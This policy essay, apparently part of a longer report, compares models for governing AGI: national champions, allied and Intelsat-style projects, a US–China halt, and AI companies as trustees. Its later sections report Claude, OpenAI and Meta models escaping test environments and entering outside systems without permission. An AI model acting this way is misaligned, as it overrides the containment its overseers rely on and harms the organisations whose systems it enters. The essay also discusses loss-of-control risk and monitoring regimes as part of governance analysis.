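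Slater made the same argument about AI. In *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Remarks Before Opening Arguments* (April 2025), she answered Google by saying that nothing would advance AI faster than an open market without gatekeepers. She expanded on this in September in *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, arguing that small companies can grow large only if established firms can't shut them out. She prefers competition law to regulation because competition law punishes particular companies for particular acts, while the cost of complying with general rules tends to protect companies that are already big. Her approach makes sense for monopolies, but it is little use against a disaster because the penalty comes after the harm is done.

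Sitaraman and Pascal add that a champion can be a security risk. A government with one supplier has to accept its prices and its politics. Their example is Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network gave him influence over the war in Ukraine. A fault or hack at a dominant company also spreads to everyone who relies on it. For this reason, the American Economic Liberties Project's *US v. Google Remedies Day 1* called an all-powerful Google "a single point of failure". Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build some AI alongside the private companies, and to make the owners of chips, data centres and models serve all customers on equal terms. Thierer would object that requiring equal terms is the public utility regulation Kahn warned about.

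History doesn't settle whether a country does better with competing companies or one chosen company. The government broke up AT&T in 1984, and the competition that followed helped American companies lead the internet. But competition didn't save the country's network equipment industry. Lucent, which inherited AT&T's equipment business, later merged with a French company, and America no longer has a large maker of mobile network equipment.

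Slater and Google both want AI to advance faster but disagree about how to achieve that. People who fear losing control of AI see the speed that competition brings as part of the danger. A champion with no close competitor at home might have time to be careful, but only if the government that chose it did not tell it to hurry out of concern about China.

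## The case for international control or a joint halt

Americans would probably decide how the rest of the world encounters AGI, whether a government project, a national champion or a group of competing companies builds it. Supporters of international control object that no single country should steer a technology that affects everyone. They also think it is dangerous for one country to try. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the United States could lose the race, that the race could start a war, or that people could lose control of the AI they were racing to build.

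Some people who accept this think careful builders could control a superintelligence, and want several countries to build one together. Others think nobody knows how to control one, and want every country to stop trying to build one.

### An American project with allies

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and published in July 2025. He modeled it on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin builds the jets for the United States and partner countries that share the cost. The likely members are Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, such as the Netherlands or France.

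The partnership would start with a pilot in which members would order a batch of next-generation chips in advance, build one data centre and train one model. If that went well, they would pay for a bigger one. Eventually chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, or only, to the partnership, so private companies would have to join or settle for smaller models. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. Users in member countries would reach the model online, or a licensed organisation in each country would receive a copy of the weights, much as a uranium enrichment plant supplies fuel to power stations under inspection.

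Belfield compares this partnership with a corporate and a national project on seven criteria, ranking the best of the three first.

| Criterion | Meaning | Corporate | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders cannot steal the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys the system before rigorous tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |
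| Non-adversarial | No race that encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Little risk of provoking a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | The system's owners cannot easily turn it on others | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could really happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria, and the other two options would tie if each criterion counted equally. But these rankings are one researcher's judgements, and they do not measure how large the differences are. Feasibility also matters more than the other criteria, because a project that never starts cannot improve safety or peace.

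The allied project rates well on peace and preventing misuse partly because secrets are harder to keep among several governments and companies. An American president could not easily plan a surprise attack with the new AI if allies had to know what the project was training, and that might reassure China too.

Yet Belfield does not expect the allies to have a vote. He thinks formal voting would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so Washington would make the decisions and inform or consult the others. The allies' main leverage would be the threat to leave, withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips, and perhaps start a rival project. Belfield doubts that this threat is very credible, because the East Asian allies depend on American protection from China. It would also be weakest when the allies most needed it, once the project had its chips and a finished AGI. Britain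 could do little when the United States ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, because it had already contributed its scientists and research to the American bomb project.

He also argues that allies would share a cost few companies could bear, since a data centre and training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company". But the biggest American technology companies already plan to spend that much between them, so allies now have more to offer in chips and restraint than in money.

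Belfield would leave China out of the partnership because he thinks the risk of theft would be too great. A companion agreement would deny the best chips to any country without certified AI regulation. In return, the partnership could show China edited risk assessments and evidence that it was not secretly training AI. Poorer countries might bargain for a share of the benefits, as they have done by offering access to their plants and genetic material, but Belfield leaves open what they would offer in this case.

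### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a project modelled on Intelsat, in which allies would have real votes. He wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time, so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion without being overtaken. He also wants to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship that controls superintelligence. Like Baruch's atomic authority, the project would control all the most dangerous work, but one country would hold most of the votes.

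The nine founders in MacAskill's proposal are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which chipmaking depends on. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later, and he leaves out China because he assumes the United States would refuse to have it as a founder.

Ownership would determine each country's votes. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that keep the rules, half split equally and half by population. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would receive only profits and no votes.

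Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one. If companies bought the whole 23%, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77. That is just over two-thirds, so if the project counted only voting shares, the United States could win a major vote by itself without the founders' condition. Leaving that condition out, as MacAskill's draft treaty does, would remove the main check on American power.

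He adds physical safeguards in case Washington ignores the rules. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among the founders, using a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. If six of the nine founders must agree, the method hides the key in a curve that any six points determine, and gives each founder one point. Six founders can redraw the curve and read the key, but five learn nothing, because infinitely many such curves pass through their points. This protects the weights in storage, but computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, and half the project's computing power would be on American soil.

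That is why the founders' kill switches matter, though MacAskill concedes in Forethought's notes that the United States might not accept them. A milder version would give each founder its own share of the chips and let it destroy that share if the others broke the agreement.

Countries outside the project would need its permission for any training run above 10^27 calculations and would have to refrain from attacking its members. Those that complied could buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products. They would also get part of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that did not comply would lose all AI-related trade.

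MacAskill acknowledges that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". He thinks the US government might accept limits on that dominance in exchange for money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. He admits such threats look unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe they are about to lose all their power.

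The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it could get far enough ahead to pause. This would make AGI arrive sooner. MacAskill would gladly accept that in return for more control over the final stages, but the trade makes sense only if the builders use their lead to stop when they need to. He has become more hesitant about the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to learn how to make AI safe.

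### A month to negotiate

A treaty signed now would have to deal with problems nobody has seen yet. In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, Forethought suggests waiting to negotiate until the danger is close, but agreeing in advance on what to do then. Experts would choose warning signs, such as results on AI tests, investment and economic growth, and a panel would decide when an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would then keep an earlier promise to stop frontier development for one month and call an international convention.

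Other countries could send delegates to the convention only if they also verifiably paused training and did not try to steal models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, the resources of space, the protection of democracy when machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of AI systems that might be conscious. The convention would not own any models, and the benefits each country received would depend on the treaties. The United States would probably still have the final say, as it largely did in drafting the United Nations Charter.

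A one-month pause is short enough to be realistic. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so America could pause and still be ahead. Delegates could use AI to help them deliberate, and they would have a much clearer idea of what was coming than they would today.

The plan's main weakness is that if AI advanced very quickly, the explosion might be well under way before the delegates arrived. MacAskill thinks an explosion over days or weeks is very unlikely, and he would have the pause start automatically if countries could agree to that beforehand. Another objection is that a country about to become all-powerful could ignore whatever it signed. He replies that leaders might keep their word anyway, and that the treaties could require further development to take place in a joint project. Only the second reply addresses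 distrust of the leaders, and it brings back the problem of designing such a project.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think a month is far too little. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. They think an international body would know no better than a company how to make it safe, so they want nobody to build it until researchers have solved that problem, which could take decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify such a halt.

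The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. They would initially be the only members of its executive council, each with a veto. A technical body would run the system. Its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but any change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The limits depend on how many calculations go into training a model:

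- **Above 10^24:** no new training run could take place, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24:** an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run, which could use only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10^22:** anyone could train a model without permission.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10^23 calculations. The upper limit for training new models is a thousand times lower than MacAskill's, and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

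Countries could enforce the limits by tracking chips. Within 120 days, every country would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared facility. Running efficiently, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 calculations a second, so they would need a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24. Cheating with a hidden cluster that small would therefore be slow. Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun some of the work to check that the owners had described it truthfully. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is practical because only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

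Limits on chips would not work for long by themselves, because better methods reduce the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability. Historically, that number has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable. This ban is the most intrusive part of their plan. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where some of them work and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

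The draft's provision for surprise inspections has a serious gap. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the council had agreed unanimously. The council would have only two members, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired the clause, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Under the draft, the United States and China would have to rely on their own spies and satellites to detect each other's violations.

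Companies would keep their models and data centres, and there would be no common project whose profits members could share. The ban on building superintelligence would in effect also apply to countries that refused to join. They would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and if they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then disrupt the work in other ways.

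Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a joint halt would have drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, inspections could expose secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and America would give up its technological lead. They reply that America has little to gain by keeping that lead if the result is a superintelligence nobody can control, and that a halt by America alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement, so they propose starting with smaller steps that build trust.

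Ending a halt could be as contentious as starting one. Finke found no earlier weapons or environmental treaty that set precise conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a large AI data centre. The other members could then respond if an outsider were catching up.

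A less drastic option is to halt AI work only in emergencies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2026) proposes that countries act together to suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of models or freeze funding, and help developing countries build their own expertise. The model for this is the World Health Organization's emergency committee. But that committee only gives advice, and the resulting recommendations are not binding, so an AI version would need much stronger powers to stop a determined company or government.

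### Delay, theft and authoritarian members

An international project might be too slow to stay ahead. MacAskill accepts that it would be more bureaucratic than an American one, and that this could let rivals catch up or make officials worse at handling dangerous AI. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), he would consult allies on very few decisions. This would save time, but allies could not restrain Washington on the decisions it made alone. Belfield admits that the F-35 programme, his model for an international project, is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He would have members fund one data centre at a time, so that they could stop before wasting too much money.

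More partners would also give spies more targets. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, for example, was a British citizen. Belfield replies that America already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that a project protected by its security agencies would still be safer than a private company. In 2024 he judged that no AI company could reliably keep out organised cybercriminals or dishonest employees. A halt would also carry a risk, because inspectors would see valuable code and data. The draft agreement would require them to examine this material under supervision and forbid them to take away any storage devices.

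The designs differ most over authoritarian governments. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a worldwide project, partly because he fears what many people would vote for. Forethought cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the surveyed countries most likely to join a project, the figure was still 31%.

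Scher and colleagues give China a veto because a halt without China would soon fail. This is less risky than giving China a veto in a joint project to build superintelligence, since under a halt neither side gets a superintelligence. China could still use the veto to keep the limits in place after they were no longer needed. The greater danger may be that governments abuse their new powers to watch researchers and control chips at home. Scher and colleagues answer that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse. They suggest narrow legal powers and public scrutiny to limit abuse, but it is hard to see how anyone would enforce those in a dictatorship.

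### A monopoly shared among friends

The most serious objection to MacAskill's plan is that if the project succeeded and its members agreed to do something terrible, no competitor or foreign government could stop them. Adding allies makes this worse in one respect. A single country might have to back down if others cut off its chip supply or threatened war, but Forethought acknowledges that a coalition would have more military power and fewer adversaries, and would perhaps control the whole chip supply chain.

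MacAskill relies on the members to restrain each other. He argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a group of them is much safer than one chosen at random. If each of the nine founding leaders independently had a one in ten chance of wanting to rule as a dictator, the chance that at least five of them did would be less than one in a thousand. But several democracies can go wrong at the same time, and in this project the American president could win any ordinary vote alone. The argument therefore holds only for major decisions, and only if the founders' condition is still in place after the negotiations.

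MacAskill would also make the arrangement temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Waiting would let them use advice from a superintelligence to choose a better system, but whoever controlled the AI by then might have no reason to renegotiate.

For people outside the coalition, allied control is only a partial improvement on American control. The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population, compared with about 4% for the United States alone. Forethought admits that this is unfair to most of humanity but thinks it may be the best Washington would accept. It also argues that the important step is from one ruler to a hundred million voters, because that multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only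 about ten. By the same reasoning, adding eight allies to a democratic America achieves very little, since it little more than doubles the number. The best reason to include them is that they might stop an American president from becoming a dictator, which would also protect everyone else.

Other countries would have no such power. Even if they bought every share on offer and their reserved 10% carried votes, they would have only 33% of the votes. The United States and its eight partners would have the other 67%, just enough to pass any major decision on their own.

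## Can a nation or a company hold AI in trust for everyone?

Under almost every plan for AGI, whoever controls it would make decisions for billions of people who had no part in choosing who controls it. Some candidates for that role say they would act on those people's behalf. Truman called the atomic bomb a "sacred trust". OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another person's interests before their own. Amodei writes that he founded Anthropic to reduce the risk from AI across the whole industry, as well as from its own models.

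Anyone who claims to hold AI for everyone is asking to be trusted as a trustee, and so needs to show that they would be a good one. A government that claims only to be defending its citizens doesn't need to show this for foreigners, and a company that claims only to sell software doesn't need to either. The law has long experience of what can go wrong with trustees.

### What a trustee owes

In an ordinary legal trust, one person gives property to another to manage for somebody else, such as a child who will inherit a house. The trustee can let the house or sell it, but may not profit from it without permission. The trustee has to keep accounts, and a court can dismiss one who behaves badly. Under English law, if all the beneficiaries are adults and agree, they can usually end the trust and take the property, even if the trustee would rather carry on. This suggests four questions for any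 steward of AI:

1. Who appointed it?
2. Must it act for the beneficiaries, even when that goes against its own interests?
3. Can they inspect its conduct and remove it?
4. When does the trust end, and who decides?

Under English law, someone who starts managing trust property without being appointed is called a *trustee de son tort*, or trustee by his own wrong. The courts hold such a person to a trustee's duties, but good intentions do not make them a validly appointed trustee.

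John Locke applied the idea of a trust to politics in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He wrote that a legislature has "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends", and that the people may remove it if it betrays them. He held that "the people shall be judge" of whether it has, since they appointed it. Locke also held that nobody can give away more power than they have. By that reasoning, American voters can entrust Washington with power over America but not over Kenya, because they have no power over Kenya themselves.

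In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that a state acquires a trustee's duties by holding public power over people, whether or not they consented to it. These people include foreigners, such as refugees at its border or the inhabitants of land it occupies. This partly supports the stewardship claim, because a government could owe duties to people who never voted for it. But having duties to people is different from having a right to rule them. For example, an army that occupies a town must protect the residents even if it had no right to invade.

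The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why a steward's kindness isn't enough. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines domination as being subject to someone who can interfere in your life at will. A slave whose master never beats him is still a slave, because he has to stay in the master's favour and the master might change his mind. He would be free only if he had the power to stop the master. On this view, a country with overwhelming superiority in AI would dominate the others even if it treated them generously.

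Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane set a lower standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), because they were writing about existing bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They think an institution can have a right to rule without being fully just. It should have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, do what it claims to do, and provide benefits that no realistic alternative would clearly exceed. Outsiders need information to judge this, so Buchanan and Keohane also want the institution to be open enough for critics to challenge its conduct and goals.

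The trust standard is too strict for a national government if AI turns out to be an ordinary industry. The US Federal Reserve's interest rates affect borrowers all over the world, yet few people think foreigners should help set them, and other countries can adjust because they have their own central banks. But most people who claim to be stewards of AI expect it to be far more powerful than an ordinary industry, and other countries could not adjust to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage.

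### Whom the beneficiaries would choose

Americans are about 4% of the people AI will affect, so even a perfectly democratic American project would have a mandate from only a small minority of its beneficiaries. A company gets its mandate from its founders and investors.

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many doubted that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. A Gallup survey the same year found that most Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, while fewer wanted the government or the companies to do it.

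Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. This supports the common American argument that the world would rather have the United States in charge than China. But it also suggests that most people outside the United States would not choose it if they had other options.

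These surveys measured trust in regulators, and someone might trust the European Union to write rules without wanting it to build AGI. Opinions formed when AI mostly meant chatbots may also change. Still, the results offer little support for the claim that the world has given America or an American company a mandate.

### The Pentagon and Claude

The sharpest dispute so far over who should decide what AI is for began between the Pentagon and Anthropic in the autumn of 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts.

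American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon now told Anthropic to lift every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

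On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. As Lin pointed out, the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

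At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months to phase the products out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

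Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He had a point, since American voters chose Trump, not Amodei. It would also be dangerous for officers to need a supplier's permission during a battle. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call the company whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits.

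But refusing to sell the military something is different from commanding it. The Pentagon could buy AI elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic had only contract terms, with no technical means to enforce them, and it couldn't see how the military was using Claude, so the Pentagon would largely have policed itself under either version of the contract. Under Anthropic's version, though, using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans would at least have broken a promise, even where the law allowed it.

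Neither side did much for the 96% of people who live outside the United States. A ban on autonomous killing might have protected some foreigners, but the ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans. Anthropic's policy for military customers already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had failed to give it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded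 that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

The government's behaviour also made its alarm hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

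A month later a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The case depended partly on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a trade association for technology companies, explains that the majority took the word to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, whatever the motive. A company with no hostile intentions could therefore be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deception. She warned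 that under the majority's reading, a contractor would become a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon found unreasonable. CCIA supported Anthropic in court and its members sell to the government, so it is not neutral, but its fear that ordinary licence terms could now get a supplier blacklisted follows directly from Henderson's argument.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit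 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The dispute is some evidence that the United States can hold its officials to account. A company defied the president, made the government produce its reasons, and persuaded a judge that they were inadequate. That is hard to imagine in China. But the appeals court thought national security called for more deference. In April it had refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. If AI becomes as important to national security as advocates of American stewardship expect, judges may be especially deferential on the most important decisions.

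Foreign organisations operating abroad have even less protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that they have no First Amendment rights. A Kenyan company that the US government punished for its opinions could not have made the First Amendment argument, which was Anthropic's strongest.

### The June withdrawal and the unpublished rules

In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models over a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, the government did not provide evidence or specifics.

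A good steward might sometimes have to act before it can explain itself, because a dangerous model could do serious damage within days and publishing the details of a weakness would help people exploit it. But officials could have shown their evidence to a judge or a congressional committee in private. The Cairo Review describes a decision that cloud companies, AI labs, intelligence agencies and the White House apparently improvised together, and says it is still unclear who had the authority to make it. Voters can't remove the person responsible for a bad decision if they don't know who made it.

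The system that followed is no easier to inspect. Trump ordered a voluntary review of advanced models that month. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised him for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and answers comments before a rule takes effect. The White House says it completed the review framework on 1 August. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, it did not publish the contents, name the participating companies or explain the legal basis. Allen works for Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that sued on 1 September to obtain this information.

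The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, Britain or Japan might be unable to test a model before their own citizens used it. There is good reason to keep some tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the list of companies or the framework's legal basis.

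### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits companies that train and release frontier models to four layers of oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then check the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee the process and make sure problems get fixed.

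This is a sensible way to run a company, and banks have long used something similar. But the company would hire the auditor, and the committee would be part of the company's own board. The public could not demand the auditor's findings or dismiss a careless director. According to Basu, Trump compared the document to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding". Constitutions, however, set out who holds power and how they can lose it, and courts can enforce them.

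The signatories disagree about what should follow. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for future laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might become the basis of a law.

### The companies as trustees

A company can promise to serve humanity, but company law gives the public little power to enforce the promise. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must balance profits against a public purpose and the interests of people the business affects. Under Delaware law, which governs both, only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not the intended beneficiaries, can sue directors for failing to do this.

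In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, Basu reports. American law requires companies to warn investors who might lose money, but it gives no equivalent right to people who own no shares and might be killed.

The companies have already lost control of some of their systems in small ways. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that some of their models had gone beyond their test environments. These disclosures count in the companies' favour, because a dishonest trustee would have kept quiet. But The New York Times reported in September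 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

OpenAI did pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after another problem in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pause is better evidence of good stewardship than a promise, because a company loses some of its lead every day it pauses. Still, OpenAI decided for itself when the danger had passed, while under great competitive pressure to resume.

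Employees know more than any outsider about what the companies are doing, and many of them are worried. In July more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These warnings are valuable partly because outsiders have few other sources. But employees can't remove an executive who ignores them, and those who resign lose their access.

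The companies have begun to admit outside inspectors. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access like that of Anthropic's own staff. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators get less access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which will work within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

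This is more than any law now requires, and it gives outsiders a much better view of the companies. But the comparison with bank examiners makes the companies seem more closely supervised than they are. Bank examiners work for public authorities that can fine a bank or close it, and the bank can't send them away. Anthropic chose to invite METR, and METR can only publish what it finds. Amodei wants a law requiring such evaluators, which would solve part of this problem.

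He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is the closest any company claiming stewardship has come to setting an end date for it. But Anthropic itself would decide whether that point had been reached, and by then its shareholders might have more than a trillion dollars at stake.

### When a flawed steward may be the best available

Defenders of American or corporate stewardship can accept most of these criticisms and ask who would do better. Nobody has appointed a trustee for AI, and the world has no procedure for choosing one. If Washington and the American companies gave up their power, it would probably pass to less accountable hands. Buchanan and Keohane would take this reply seriously, because they judge institutions partly against realistic alternatives. On the evidence of the past year, an American steward would answer the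 four questions better than the Chinese government would. Americans can vote the president out, and a company can take the government to court and sometimes win.

Roman law had a rule for this kind of situation. If a storm damaged a house while the owner was abroad, a neighbour could arrange the repairs without permission and claim back the cost. Many European countries still have a version of the rule. The neighbour must act in the owner's interests, account for the money, and hand the house back when the owner returns. He generally has no claim if the owner had told him to leave the house alone.

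To rely on a similar rule, a would-be steward of AI would first have to show that the danger is too urgent to wait for an agreement. That may be true of a stolen model or a newly discovered weakness, which need action within hours. It is harder to argue that AI in general is too urgent, since governments have been discussing it for years. Most of humanity can also be consulted, because other governments can say what they want if Washington asks them.

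The steward would also have to compare itself with every realistic alternative, including those it could help to create. Even if American control is better than Chinese control, control shared with allies who have real votes might be better still. A government also cannot justify its control by the absence of an international body if it helped to prevent one. The Trump administration rejected global governance of AI in February, which weakens any claim that it holds this power only because nobody else can. Amodei is in a somewhat better position because he has asked for laws that would limit his own company, but he rules out a general pause, which some of the people he claims to serve would prefer.

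Even a steward who could prove that it was justified in acting for everyone would have only temporary authority, because the justification depends on circumstances that can change. A neighbour who has mended the roof has no reason to keep the keys, and no right to knock the house down and build a better one. The same reasoning would allow a government to guard models from theft or hold back a dangerous release, since others could reverse those decisions later. It gives much weaker support to building a superintelligence, which might leave the beneficiaries with no way to take back control. A defender could reply that letting a rival build one first might be just as irreversible. That would be a good answer if the rival were about to succeed and getting there first would stop it, but the case for building would then rest on those two claims, and the idea of a trust would add little.

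A time limit also causes problems. A steward might rush to use its power before it expired, and a rival might wait until it did. But without a limit, the steward would decide when the emergency was over, as Truman did when he kept the bomb until the world could control it. A better rule is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which emergency restrictions lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. Congress could apply this rule to orders like the one in June, so that an official who withdrew a model would need someone else's approval within a month to keep the order in force.

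## Would being first bring lasting dominance?

People who hope for American stewardship of AI and people who fear American domination usually both assume that the leading country could turn its lead into power over the others and then keep that power. It might gain the power without keeping it, as the United States did with its atomic monopoly, which lasted four years. The value of a lead in AI depends partly on its size, and estimates of its size vary widely, mostly because some people count chips and others test models.

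### Years behind in chips

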